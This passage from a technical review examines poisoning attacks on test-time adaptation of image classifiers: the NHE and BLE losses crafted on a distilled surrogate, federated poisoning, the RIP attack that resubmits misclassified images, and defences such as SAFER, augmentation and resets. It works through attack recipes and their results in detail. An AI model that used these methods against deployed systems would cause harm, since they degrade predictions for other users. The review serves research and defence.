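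KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Ten training steps per batch keep the surrogate close to the adapting model. The attacker then crafts the next batch of poison on the surrogate in 40 gradient steps. None of these steps queries the service, so the attacker doesn't have to send the same image repeatedly.

This only works if the service returns probabilities for all the classes. If it returned just the top label, the attacker would have much less to copy.

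### Keeping poisoned features close to normal

An attacker who can't access other users' images could compute the attack loss on their own clean images instead. Su and colleagues found that the resulting poison works mostly by distorting the mean and variance of the batch it is in, so it has little effect on users whose images arrive in other batches. They also found that the clean images use up half of the attacker's queries.

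They instead compute the loss on the poisoned images themselves and add a penalty for unusual features. For layer $l$ of the network, they treat the features at all positions of a clean image as draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu^l$ and covariance $\Sigma^l$. They do the same for the poisoned version, with $\tilde\mu^l$ and $\tilde\Sigma^l$, and compare the two:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathcal N(\mu^l,\Sigma^l)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal N(\tilde\mu^l,\tilde\Sigma^l)\Big).$$

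Each layer's term has its own weight, which starts at zero and grows for as long as the features differ.

Su and colleagues justify the penalty with a result from learning theory that an attack that works on poisoned images should also work on benign ones if both have the same distribution. But if the features matched completely, the model would classify the poisoned images as accurately as the clean ones, and there would be no attack. The penalty matches only means and covariances, so the prediction can still change. The explanation in their appendix is more convincing. The model learns a wrong label for an image whose early features look normal, so the error carries over to benign images with similar features.

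### High entropy with no weight on the true class

TePA's high-entropy images may still have the correct class as their top guess. Su and colleagues' Notch High Entropy attack (NHE) rules this out. For an image with true class $y$ among $K$ classes, it pulls the surrogate's probabilities towards

$$Q_k=\begin{cases}0 & k=y,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{K-1} & k\neq y,\end{cases}\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{NHE}}=-\sum_k Q_k\log\hat p_k .$$

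The attacker knows the true class because the images are the attacker's own.

As with maximum entropy, an image that hit this target exactly would leave TENT's logits unchanged, so the attack depends on the image falling slightly short of it. Suppose that, out of ten classes, one wrong class has probability 0.30, the true class 0.02, and the other eight 0.085 each. The entropy is 2.12, close to the maximum of 2.30, but TENT's step still raises the first class's logit, with a gradient of 0.27, and lowers the true class's logit a little further.

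### Confident errors spread evenly over the classes

A filter that rejects uncertain images would stop most NHE poison, so the attacker's alternative is to make the model confidently wrong. The simplest way is to push each image away from its true class, as in an ordinary evasion attack, but many images then end up in whichever wrong class the model tends to predict. Methods such as EATA and ROID give less weight to images that repeat an overrepresented prediction, so they partly discount this poison.

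The Balanced Low Entropy attack (BLE) avoids the pile-up by giving every class its own wrong target:

1. The attacker keeps a running average $C_{k,q}$ of the probability that the surrogate gives to class $q$ for images of class $k$.
2. From this table, the attacker chooses a one-to-one mapping from true classes to wrong ones that makes the total of the selected entries as large as possible.
3. Each image is then optimized by minimizing $-\log\hat p_{M(y)}$, where $M(y)$ is the wrong class paired with $y$.

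For example, if the surrogate tends to confuse cats with dogs, the attacker alters cat images so that they are classified as "dog" with high confidence, and no other class may use "dog" as its target.

### What each part contributes

Su and colleagues also crafted the poison on the frozen source model and on the current model itself, to measure how much the surrogate helps. The table gives TENT's error rate on benign CIFAR-10-C images, which is 19.7% without an attack.

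| Model used for crafting | BLE | BLE with penalty | NHE | NHE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 19.3% | 38.1% | 63.0% | 37.3% |
| Distilled surrogate | 20.2% | 54.1% | 72.8% | 73.9% |
| Current model | 25.1% | 56.8% | 72.0% | 73.6% |

The surrogate was almost as useful to the attacker as the real weights, so keeping the current weights secret offers little protection if the service returns detailed probabilities. An attacker who ignored the service's outputs and used the source model instead could still raise TENT's error to 63.0%.

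BLE had almost no effect without the feature penalty. Against TENT, the penalty barely helped NHE, and it made NHE much weaker when the attacker used the source model. The penalty helped NHE more against methods with filters. On CIFAR-100-C, for instance, it raised SAR's error from 31.7% to 56.1%.

### Error rates on CIFAR-10-C

The model processes images with all 15 corruptions at severity 5 without a reset. The paper's appendix describes poisoned batches placed between benign ones, although its formal definition combines both in one batch. When the batches are separate, the poison can raise the error on benign images only through what the model retains. The table reports the error rate on benign images, which Su and colleagues call the "attack success rate". TTAC, the only new method, updates the whole feature extractor to align its features with stored statistics from the source data.

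| Method | No attack | Adapted Distribution Invading Attack | BLE | NHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 18.6% | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

The unadapted model misclassifies 43.8% of these images. Poisoned TENT and RPL models misclassify many more, so their users would be better off without adaptation. Poisoned CoTTA and ROID models keep nearly all of the benefit of adaptation.

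These results only partly support the claim that earlier work overstated the risk. The Distribution Invading Attack is much less effective when the attacker must craft it on the source model and use other images in place of the benign ones. But for TENT and RPL, the attack that follows the stricter rules is the most damaging. The methods that resist it have components that the simplest self-training methods lack.

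CoTTA's resistance also depends on how the attacker spaces the poisoned images over time. When the attacker concentrated the same number of them in a short period, NHE raised CoTTA's error from 16.2% to 20.9%. That increase is still small, but it is about four times the increase with evenly spaced poison.

Su and colleagues also tested attacks that poisoned less than half the stream. The next table shows each method's results under the attack that was most effective against it.

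| Poisoned share | TENT, no attack | TENT, NHE | EATA, no attack | EATA, BLE | SAR, no attack | SAR, BLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.7% | 39.2% | 18.0% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 62.2% | 17.8% | 28.3% | 18.9% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 19.7% | 73.9% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 18.9% | 26.8% |

The paper concludes that both attacks are effective at every budget. This is true of NHE on TENT, where poisoning 10% of the stream nearly doubles the error, but it is hard to accept for SAR, which loses less than one point of accuracy at the same share.

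On ImageNet-C, every poisoned model still had a lower error rate than the unadapted model's 82.1%. NHE raised TENT's error from 63.5% to 78.0% and SAR's from 61.3% to 72.6%. CoTTA was less robust here than on the CIFAR benchmarks. The simple attack that pushes each image away from its true class hurt it most, raising its error from 63.0% to 68.8% when the poison was evenly spaced and from 62.5% to 72.4% when it was concentrated.

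### Two odd results on CIFAR-100-C

On CIFAR-100-C with no attack, TENT has an error rate of 60.3%, compared with 46.2% for the model that never adapts. TENT does worse because its self-training compounds early mistakes over the long stream. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) reports nearly the same error rate, 60.9%, for TENT on a stream without resets or an attacker, and attributes it to heavy error accumulation.

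The same thing doesn't happen with ten classes. In *RDumb* (2023), TENT had not collapsed on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images. In a shorter test of 256 batches in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, some corruptions appeared twice, and TENT's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% the second. Telling 100 classes apart is harder, so more of the guesses that TENT reinforces are wrong, which may explain the difference.

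NHE raises TENT's error on CIFAR-100-C to 92.1% by speeding up a failure that was already under way. CoTTA gives a better indication of the attack's own effect, since its error rises from 32.1% to at most 32.8% under the two new attacks.

The other odd result is that one poisoning method lowered the error rate. Su and colleagues used a 2021 method for poisoning training data, called Adversarial Poisoning, which alters each image so that the source model assigns it to the next class in the list. When these images made up half the stream, TENT's error fell from 60.3% to 33.9%, and RPL's fell from 47.1% to 34.3%.

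The images probably act as an anchor. The source model classifies them confidently, and their wrong labels are spread over all 100 classes. As the model drifts under TENT, its predictions on these images become less confident, and the entropy steps then push it back towards parameters that classify them confidently. The labels look wrong to a person, but they match the features the network uses.

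The other results fit this explanation. Adversarial Poisoning made almost no difference to TENT on CIFAR-10-C (19.7% without it and 19.6% with it), where there is no drift to correct. On CIFAR-100-C, it left EATA at about 32% and brought TENT close to the 32% that EATA, SAR and CoTTA reach without an attack. A direct test would be to add ordinary images that the source model classifies confidently, in equal numbers per class, and see whether they also stabilize TENT.

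### Which defences worked

Su and colleagues started from plain entropy minimization and added one safeguard at a time to find out why some methods resist poisoning. The table gives error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C images under each attack.

| Configuration | BLE | NHE |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Entropy minimization | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| With an entropy threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
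| With threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| With threshold, augmentation and weight averaging | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| With all of these and random restoration | 20.4% | 20.3% |

The threshold admits an image only if the entropy of the model's prediction is below $0.05\ln K$. With ten classes that is about 0.115, so the model must assign roughly 98% probability to one class. The threshold therefore blocks much more of the high-entropy poison than of the low-entropy poison.

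Augmentation brought the largest further improvement, about 22 points against BLE and 16 against NHE. It requires the model to give similar predictions for an image and randomly altered copies of it. Finely tuned noise often stops working when the image is altered, so the copies can pull the prediction back towards the right class.

Weight averaging uses CoTTA's teacher, from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*. After each update of the student's weights $\theta$, the teacher's weights $\theta'$ move by

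$$\theta'\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta'+(1-\alpha)\,\theta,\qquad \alpha=0.999 .$$

In CoTTA, the teacher also supplies the predictions that users receive. Its weights are a moving average of the student's, so poison has to shift that average before it can affect those predictions. Each update contributes 0.1% of the new average, and the original weights' share falls to half after about 690 updates.

The teacher's slow change may make the defence look stronger than it is. A pass through CIFAR-10-C at one severity contains 150,000 images, or 750 batches of 200. After 750 updates, the source weights still make up 47% of the teacher. A longer attack might do more damage, though the teacher also guides the student and so slows the student's drift.

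Averaging was added after augmentation, when the error under NHE was already 20.1% and there was little left to improve, so the ablation doesn't show how much averaging helps by itself. Randomly restoring 1% of the weights at each step added nothing to the full combination, but by itself it lowered the error to 29.7% under BLE and 50.7% under NHE. The ablation doesn't include error rates without an attack, but the full combination's error under attack is close to TENT's 19.7% without one.

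The attacks were only partly adapted to these defences. Su and colleagues designed BLE to pass an entropy filter and to avoid penalties for class imbalance, but neither attack accounts for augmentation or weight averaging. The surrogate learns to imitate the defended model's answers, but the attacker never optimizes the poison to survive random changes to the image or to move a slow average over many batches. The low error rates in the last rows show protection against an attacker who hasn't planned for augmentation or weight averaging.

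A better-prepared attacker would probably do more damage. Weight averaging blocked most of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack until they added augmentation to the attack. A later attack, RIP, exploits augmentation itself.

### Poison that spreads between devices

In federated learning, many devices share a model without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to the devices, each device updates its copy on local images, and the server combines the changes. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025; later at a CVPR 2026 workshop) extends Su and colleagues' attack to devices that use TTA for their local updates.

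If device $i$ contributes a change $\Delta\theta_i$ based on $n_i$ images, the server computes

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\eta\sum_i\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\,\Delta\theta_i .$$

In this system, an attack can spread from one device to another through the combined weights, but not through batch statistics, because users never share a batch. The attacker doesn't see the other devices' changes but can estimate their average from the last few versions of the shared model. The attacker adds a planned malicious change to this estimate to predict the next shared model, and uses that prediction as the surrogate. The attacker then crafts poison with the NHE or BLE loss and a simpler feature penalty that matches only means and variances.

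This attacker has more information than the one in Su and colleagues' tests because the server sends out the actual weights every round. Unsurprisingly, full white-box access made the attack only slightly stronger.

The main experiments use ten devices, five of them malicious. Half of the images on each malicious device are poisoned, which is a quarter of all images. The table gives the accuracy of the benign devices, first when no device shares its updates and then when the server averages them.

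| Method | Benchmark | No sharing, no attack | No sharing, attack | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | CIFAR-10-C | 81.1% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 78.0% |
| TENT | CIFAR-100-C | 68.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% |
| CoTTA | CIFAR-10-C | 81.8% | 78.5% | 81.6% | 74.8% |
| CoTTA | CIFAR-100-C | 66.2% | 61.7% | 65.9% | 50.7% |

The attack removes most of the benefit of adaptation on CIFAR-100-C, where the unadapted model reaches 53.2% on the benign devices. Most of the benefit remains on CIFAR-10-C, where the unadapted model reaches 56.7%.

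Iftee and colleagues conclude that CoTTA suffers more than TENT because it updates more parameters. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that CoTTA is robust, but their control casts doubt on their conclusion. Without sharing, no poison can reach a benign device, yet CoTTA's accuracy there still falls by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4.5 on CIFAR-100-C. Something other than the attack must cause this drop, perhaps a difference in the data or in the runs. If we subtract it, CoTTA loses about 3.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 10.8 on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 3.1 and 11.6 for TENT, so the two methods look about equally vulnerable. CoTTA still does worse than it did in the centralized tests, but the federated experiments don't show why.

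Adding the feature penalty to NHE against TENT lowered benign accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 58.3% to 55.2%, but on CIFAR-10-C it weakened the attack slightly, raising accuracy from 77.5% to 78.0%. Iftee and colleagues' statement that the combination always does the most damage is therefore too strong.

Accuracy was also lower with smaller batches, falling on CIFAR-100-C from 63.5% with 200 images per device to 47.0% with ten. Small batches give poor estimates of the mean and variance even without an attacker, so the poison may account for only part of this drop.

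A malicious device could also send the server a harmful weight change without making any poisoned images. Iftee and colleagues compare different kinds of poisoned images with each other, but not with this simpler attack. They tested four ways of combining updates and got nearly identical results, but none of the four was designed to resist malicious devices.

### SAFER, a defence that compares altered copies

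The 2026 paper *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* builds a defence around augmentation. Its method, SAFER, wraps around an existing TTA method and replaces each prediction with a weighted average over several versions of the image:

1. Make four altered copies of each image. Every copy includes some blurring or removal of fine detail, to weaken adversarial noise.
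2. Compute the features of the original and the copies.
3. For each version, measure how strongly its features correlate with those of the other versions, and set negative scores to zero.
4. Drop the version with the lowest score and average the remaining predictions, weighted by their scores.
5. Pass the average to the TTA method, which updates the model as usual.

The original image carries the full adversarial noise, so it should match the smoothed copies least and drop out. SAFER needs no retraining, but with five versions per image, the main computation takes about five times as long.

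Its developers tested it on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained the source model on three of the styles, adapted it to the fourth, and averaged the results over the four possible choices. The attacker crafts the images on a surrogate and may change each pixel by up to $8/255$. The table gives accuracy on the whole stream.

| Method | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
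|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| TENT with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| TENT with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

JPEG compression alone provides most of the improvement. Cong and colleagues found that JPEG did not stop their poison, but their attack allowed changes four times as large and damaged the model through its updates.

These scores include the attacked images. When all the images are attacked, there are no benign users left to harm, so the last column mainly measures evasion. An unadapted model can't be poisoned, but its accuracy on paintings still drops from 78.8% to 12.4% when every image is attacked.

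The middle column allows a rough estimate of the harm to other users. A frozen model's accuracy on a half-attacked stream should be midway between its accuracy on the unattacked and fully attacked streams, and on PACS it is (58.6%, against a midpoint of 58.8%). TENT scores 3.5 points below its midpoint. If its accuracy on the attacked images is the same as in the fully attacked stream, its accuracy on the benign half has fallen by about seven points. The same calculation for SAFER gives a drop of about three points. SAFER therefore seems to reduce the damage to benign images, but the attack optimizes for evasion, and nobody has tested SAFER against NHE or BLE.

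SAFER also links users in a new way, because it computes the correlations over the whole batch and applies the same weights to every image in it. An attacker who controls enough of a batch might influence which version the system drops for everyone else.

In a test in the supplement, SAFER gave much less protection against an attacker who knew its augmentations and had access to the deployed model. The attacker optimized against SAFER itself, averaging the gradient over random sets of altered copies. On a stream of attacked paintings, SAFER had kept about 73% accuracy against images from the surrogate. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 18% when the attacker used one random set per step, and to 6% or 7% with eight. The test doesn't separate the effect of knowing the augmentations from the effect of having access to the model. Using the same averaging on a surrogate would be a fairer test of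 SAFER, and of the augmentation defence in Su and colleagues' ablation.

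## The RIP attack, which resubmits misclassified images

An attacker can also poison an adapting model without altering any images. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes an attack called Reusing of Incorrect Predictions (RIP), in which the attacker finds images of one class that the model misclassifies and keeps resubmitting them. The attack is cumulative because self-training reinforces the wrong answer each time. The images are ordinary ones, with no adversarial noise for a detector to find.

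### What the attacker needs

The attack is a short loop:

1. Choose a victim class, such as dogs, and submit labelled images of it.
2. Compare the model's answers with the true labels and keep the images it got wrong.
3. Build the next batch from the errors collected so far, and repeat.

RIP is a black-box attack in which the attacker sees only the predicted labels and knows nothing about the network, the TTA method or other users' images. Hoang and colleagues call it the first black-box attack on TTA. They class Cong and colleagues' attack as white-box, but that overstates the attacker's access, since that attacker never sees the target's weights. Unlike that attack, though, RIP needs neither a surrogate model nor knowledge of the TTA method.

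In other respects this attacker is unusually strong. The main experiments run for 500 rounds with batches of 64, or 32,000 submissions, with no benign images from other users, so the attacker in effect controls the whole stream. The tests of crafted poison mostly gave the attacker half of the stream or less. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack occupies the stream for a long time, but they don't test a smaller share.

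The attacker also repeats images many times. CIFAR-100-C has only 100 images per class for each corruption, so an attacker who fills every batch must send each image at least 320 times on average. Rejecting repeated images would be an obvious first defence, but Hoang and colleagues don't try it. An attacker could probably get past a check for exact matches by cropping the images slightly.

### Two definitions of collapse

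The attacker's goal is collapse, which the same three researchers had defined in earlier work, Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*. Let $Y_t$ be the true class of an image at step $t$ and $\hat Y_t$ the predicted class. A model has collapsed from step $\tau$ if there is a non-empty set of classes $\tilde{\mathcal Y}$ such that

$$\Pr\{Y_t\in\tilde{\mathcal Y}\}>0\quad\text{but}\quad \lim_{t\to\tau}\Pr\{\hat Y_t\in\tilde{\mathcal Y}\}=0 .$$

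Images of these classes still arrive, but the model no longer predicts those classes. Hoang and colleagues consider this irreversible without a reset, because a class the model never predicts also never appears among its pseudo-labels, so self-training can't bring it back.

*RDumb* uses "collapse" differently, for any model whose accuracy falls below that of the frozen source model. A model that loses one class out of 100 has collapsed by the first definition but may not have by this one. The loss lowers its accuracy on balanced data by at most one percentage point, so it may still be more accurate than the source model.

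### How wrong predictions move the boundary

Hoang and colleagues explain RIP with a toy two-class Gaussian mixture classifier. Each image is a single number $x$. The classifier keeps an estimated mean and variance for each class and assigns $x$ to the class that makes it more likely. When the two variances are equal, the decision boundary lies halfway between the estimated means.

For each batch, the classifier does the following:

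1. It labels every $x$ using the current estimates.
2. It makes augmented copies by adding noise, $\tilde x=x+\delta$ with $\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma)$. The noise stands in for the random rotations and colour changes that TTA methods apply to images.
3. It moves the estimates for each class $y$ towards the data that received that label:
$$\hat\mu_y\leftarrow\alpha\,\hat\mu_y+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E[\tilde x\mid\hat y=y],$$
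with a similar rule for the variance. A class that receives no data keeps its old estimates.

In the simulation, class 0 has mean $-1$, class 1 has mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The boundary starts at 0.5, so 6.7% of class 1 is misclassified. Suppose the attacker picks class 1 as the victim and sends only those misclassified points. They average about 0.06, and the classifier assigns them all to class 0, so the mean of class 0 rises from $-1$ towards 0.06.

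If the variances stay fixed, the boundary moves towards $(0.06+2)/2=1.03$, which puts 17% of class 1 on the wrong side. The attacker can then send newly misclassified images from deeper inside the victim class. These average about 0.50 and move the boundary to 1.25.

Without augmentation, the boundary eventually stops moving. With fixed variances, it stops near 1.39, where the classifier gets 27% of class 1 wrong. It goes no further because none of the resubmitted points is labeled 1, so the estimated mean of class 1 stays at 2.

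According to Hoang and colleagues, augmentation removes this limit. The augmented copies spread out around each misclassified point, and some land across the boundary, in the victim class's region. When the model learns the wrong label for those copies too, the boundary moves past them, and the next misclassified images come from deeper in that region.

Their simulation used 1,000 points, 120 steps and noise of $\sigma=0.2$:

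| Resubmitted errors | Augmentation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | nearly all predictions end up in one class |
| no | yes | no collapse |
| yes | no | the boundary shifts, but no total collapse |
| yes | yes, with slower averaging (larger $\alpha$) | the collapse is only partial |

However, the explanation is incomplete for this toy model. The noise has zero mean, so copies that keep the wrong label don't change the average of class 0 and can only increase its variance, which has little effect. If the variances also update, the boundary settles at about 1.52 without noise, with 31% of class 1 on the wrong side, and at about 1.55 with noise, with 33% on the wrong side.

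A total collapse probably depends on how the augmented copies are labeled. In the TTA methods that Hoang and colleagues describe, the classifier labels them itself. Copies that land just past the boundary would then get the label 1 and become the only new data for class 1. The estimated distribution of class 1 would shrink to a narrow band near the boundary, and most real class 1 points would be so far from that band that they would fit class 0 better.

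### Error rates for seven methods

The main experiments attack seven TTA methods using images with impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Three of these methods have not appeared earlier in this report. RoTTA keeps a class-balanced memory of recent images and adapts to those, TRIBE adds a normalization layer that balances the classes, and PeTTA is Hoang and colleagues' own method for preventing collapse. RMT is the method from *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*.

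The table gives the error rate averaged over all classes, over the 500 steps and over ten attacks with different victim classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, RIP | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, RIP | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, RIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.9% | 72.9% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| PeTTA | 33.9% | 47.0% | 36.3% | 46.2% | 74.4% | 81.7% |
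| RoTTA | 44.9% | 58.7% | 37.5% | 53.5% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| ROID | 28.4% | 37.2% | 28.9% | 47.3% | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| TRIBE | 45.4% | 55.0% | 36.1% | 56.9% | 77.4% | 79.8% |
| RMT | 28.7% | 35.0% | 33.7% | 41.6% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| EATA | 29.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| CoTTA | 31.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 43.8% | 75.2% | 75.9% |

The attack does the most damage on CIFAR-100-C, where every attacked model does worse than the frozen one, though CoTTA did so even without an attack. On CIFAR-10-C, all seven attacked models keep much of the benefit of adaptation. The table's averages include the early rounds, before most of the damage, so methods whose error keeps climbing end the attack with higher error than the table shows.

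CoTTA resists the attack best on both CIFAR benchmarks, losing 3.1 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.2 on CIFAR-100-C. EATA is unaffected on ImageNet-C but loses 13.3 points on CIFAR-100-C, so Hoang and colleagues overrate it when they name both methods as the most resilient.

These figures measure error, not how often the model still predicts the victim class, so they don't directly show whether the models collapsed. Confusion matrices for three victim classes on CIFAR-10-C are better evidence, because they show each victim class's images moving into the class the model most often confused them with.

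On CIFAR-100-C, the attack also causes many errors outside the victim class. Misclassifying every image of one class would raise the average error by at most one point, but ROID's rose by 18.4 points and TRIBE's by 20.8. The attacker's batches contain only one true class, which can harm TTA even when nobody selects for errors. A control that sent correctly classified images of a single class would show how much of the damage comes from the errors themselves, but Hoang and colleagues don't report one.

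### How augmentation helps this attack

Hoang and colleagues then varied one component at a time in a simple baseline, running all the tests on CIFAR-10-C. The baseline updates the BN scales and shifts, trains on augmented copies, and averages its weights with $\alpha=0.99$.

- **Loss.** Losses computed on augmented copies were more vulnerable than plain entropy.
- **Strength of augmentation.** The damage grew over five levels, from rotations of at most one degree to rotations of up to 15 degrees with large changes in brightness. The strongest level is the usual one in practice.
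- **Source of the pseudo-labels.** Labels from the fast-changing student did more harm than labels from the averaged teacher.
- **Averaging.** Slower averaging reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

The attack also worked on the baseline with four other corruptions and with batches of 8 to 256 images. Increasing the batch size helped the attacker up to about 64 images.

The test of augmentation strength is the most convincing because it leaves the loss unchanged. Its result is compatible with the evidence that augmentation protects against crafted noise, such as the experiments in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. Augmentation disrupts finely tuned noise, but a RIP image contains none. If the model mistakes a grainy photo of a dog for a cat, it will probably make the same mistake on a slightly rotated copy. Training on the copies then teaches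 it to label a range of similar images "cat", including images of dogs it used to recognize.

Hoang and colleagues overstate the role of augmentation when they write that RIP can succeed only if the method uses it. By their own description, EATA doesn't use augmentation, yet RIP raised its error on CIFAR-100-C by 45% in relative terms, more than it raised RoTTA's. CoTTA does use augmentation, and RIP barely affected it. CoTTA gets its pseudo-labels from a slowly updated teacher model, which seems to matter at least as much as augmentation.

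The RIP paper also tests three defences on the baseline: replaying source images during adaptation, pulling features towards stored class averages from the source data, and mixing the source weights back in. All reduced the damage, but none stopped it. Dropping augmentation would lower accuracy when there is no attack.

Later work has mostly ignored RIP. Nguyen and Nguyen compare their 2026 attack with earlier ones by Cong, Wu, Su, Rifat and their colleagues, but not with RIP, and no published defence seems to target it by name.

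### Collapse without an attacker

An adapting model can also collapse on ordinary images. In *Uncovering the Risk of Model Collapsing in Self-Supervised Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) describe both RIP and long, repetitive streams as causes of model collapse. A surveillance camera, for instance, records the same changes of light every day, and small errors can build up with each cycle.

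The 2023 paper analyses this with the same toy model, without augmentation. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the estimated mean of class 0 to the true mean of class 1, $p_0$ the true share of class 0, and $\epsilon_t$ the share of points labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. With $\alpha$ defined as above,

$$d_t-d_{t-1}\le(1-\alpha)\,p_0\left(|\mu_0-\mu_1|-\frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right).$$

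The mean of class 0 is certain to drift towards class 1 whenever $\epsilon_t>1-d_{t-1}/|\mu_0-\mu_1|$. At the start, any error is enough. Once the mean has moved a quarter of the way, more than a quarter of the points labelled 0 must be mislabelled to guarantee further drift. Collapse therefore requires an error rate that keeps growing. A RIP batch is an extreme case because every point labelled 0 is mislabelled, but the theorem doesn't formally cover it because it assumes a fixed mix of classes.

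To test real methods, Hoang and colleagues ran each one through the same sequence of corruptions 20 times. Images of the same class tended to arrive together. The table gives error rates for the first and last runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 | CIFAR-10-C, visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | ImageNet-C, visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| CoTTA | 82.2% | 89.3% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
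| EATA | 81.6% | 89.4% | 60.4% | 99.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 99.6% |
| ROID | 72.7% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Periodic resets | 31.1% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 23.0% | 65.3% | 60.2% |

The ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking under RIP. CoTTA, which resisted the attack best, fails on the first visit. PeTTA stays stable for all 20 visits, but RIP raised its error on CIFAR-10-C by a relative 39%, the largest increase of any method on that dataset.

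PeTTA's safeguard may not detect the attack. For each predicted class, it tracks how far the average features have moved from their values in the source model. As that distance grows, PeTTA slows its updates and pulls the weights back harder. But an image of a dog that the model misclassifies as a cat probably has cat-like features already, so adding it to the "cat" average would change that average little. Stability on a long benign stream is therefore poor evidence that a method resists poisoning.

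### Periodic resets to the source model

The simplest remedy for collapse is to restore the source weights at fixed intervals. *RDumb* does this every 1,000 batches of 64 images and adapts with ETA's filtered entropy loss between resets. The paper tests the method on streams of 7.5 million images whose corruptions change gradually. At medium difficulty, average accuracy was 17.3% for the frozen model, 1.4% for TENT, 7.7% for CoTTA, 35.4% for EATA and 38.9% for RDumb.

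Resets lower accuracy only slightly because the model adapts again quickly. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches. In the developers' tuning tests, resetting every 1,000 batches gave 46.7% accuracy, every 2,000 gave 46.4%, and every 125 gave 42.1%.

Hoang and colleagues don't test resets against RIP. An attack of 500 batches fits between two resets at the standard interval. Resetting every 125 batches would interrupt it, but that interval performed 4.6 points worse in the tuning tests. The attacker could also resume immediately after a reset, since restoring the same weights brings back much the same errors, so resets would probably limit how long the damage lasts without preventing it.

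Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when the model shows signs of collapse. Their method, ASR, averages the logits over a batch, converts the average to probabilities $\hat p_c$, and computes

$$\mathcal C_t=\sum_c\hat p_c\log\hat p_c .$$

This is the negative of the entropy, so it rises when predictions concentrate on a few classes. When $\mathcal C_t$ exceeds its running average, ASR resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers when the excess is larger. On the hardest version of the gradual benchmark, ROID with a ResNet-50 reached 12.5% accuracy alone, 15.4% with periodic resets and 22.2% with ASR.

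A RIP batch should trigger a reset, because the model assigns most of its images to one or two wrong classes. An attacker might avoid this by slowly increasing the share of resubmitted errors, since the running average adjusts to skewed predictions. Forcing needless resets would probably achieve little, because accuracy improved when Lim and colleagues made ASR reset too readily.

Resetting also assumes that the source model is worth returning to. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) warns that resetting to a highly unreliable source model can do harm. It also reports that every reset method did worse than plain ROID on the hardest streams with a vision transformer. Lim and colleagues found the opposite with the same type of network. In their results, ROID scored 14.3% alone, with large variation between runs, and 25.7% with periodic resets.

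Other signals could trigger a reset. *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* (2026) bases its resets on patterns in how predicted labels flip over time. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's uncertainty to estimate whether its error has passed a set limit, and calibrates the alarm with labelled source images. RIP could weaken an uncertainty signal, since it makes the model more confident in its mistakes. The operator could instead run the adapted model on the labelled images at intervals and check its accuracy on each class. The next check would reveal any class the model had stopped predicting, however confident the model was.

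## An attack that misclassifies only images carrying a trigger

RIP and the poisoning attacks before it make a model worse for many users, which an operator may eventually notice. Nguyen and Nguyen designed a more selective attack. The attacker chooses a visible mark, called a trigger, and a target class. The attacker wants the model to assign any image with the trigger to that class, while its other predictions look normal to an operator who has no labels.

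In the main tests on CIFAR-10-C, the model assigned between 79% and 96% of the triggered images to the target class. The attack achieved its second goal only in a narrow sense. The mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal, but the model misclassified far more ordinary images than before.

### The Feature Collapse Attack

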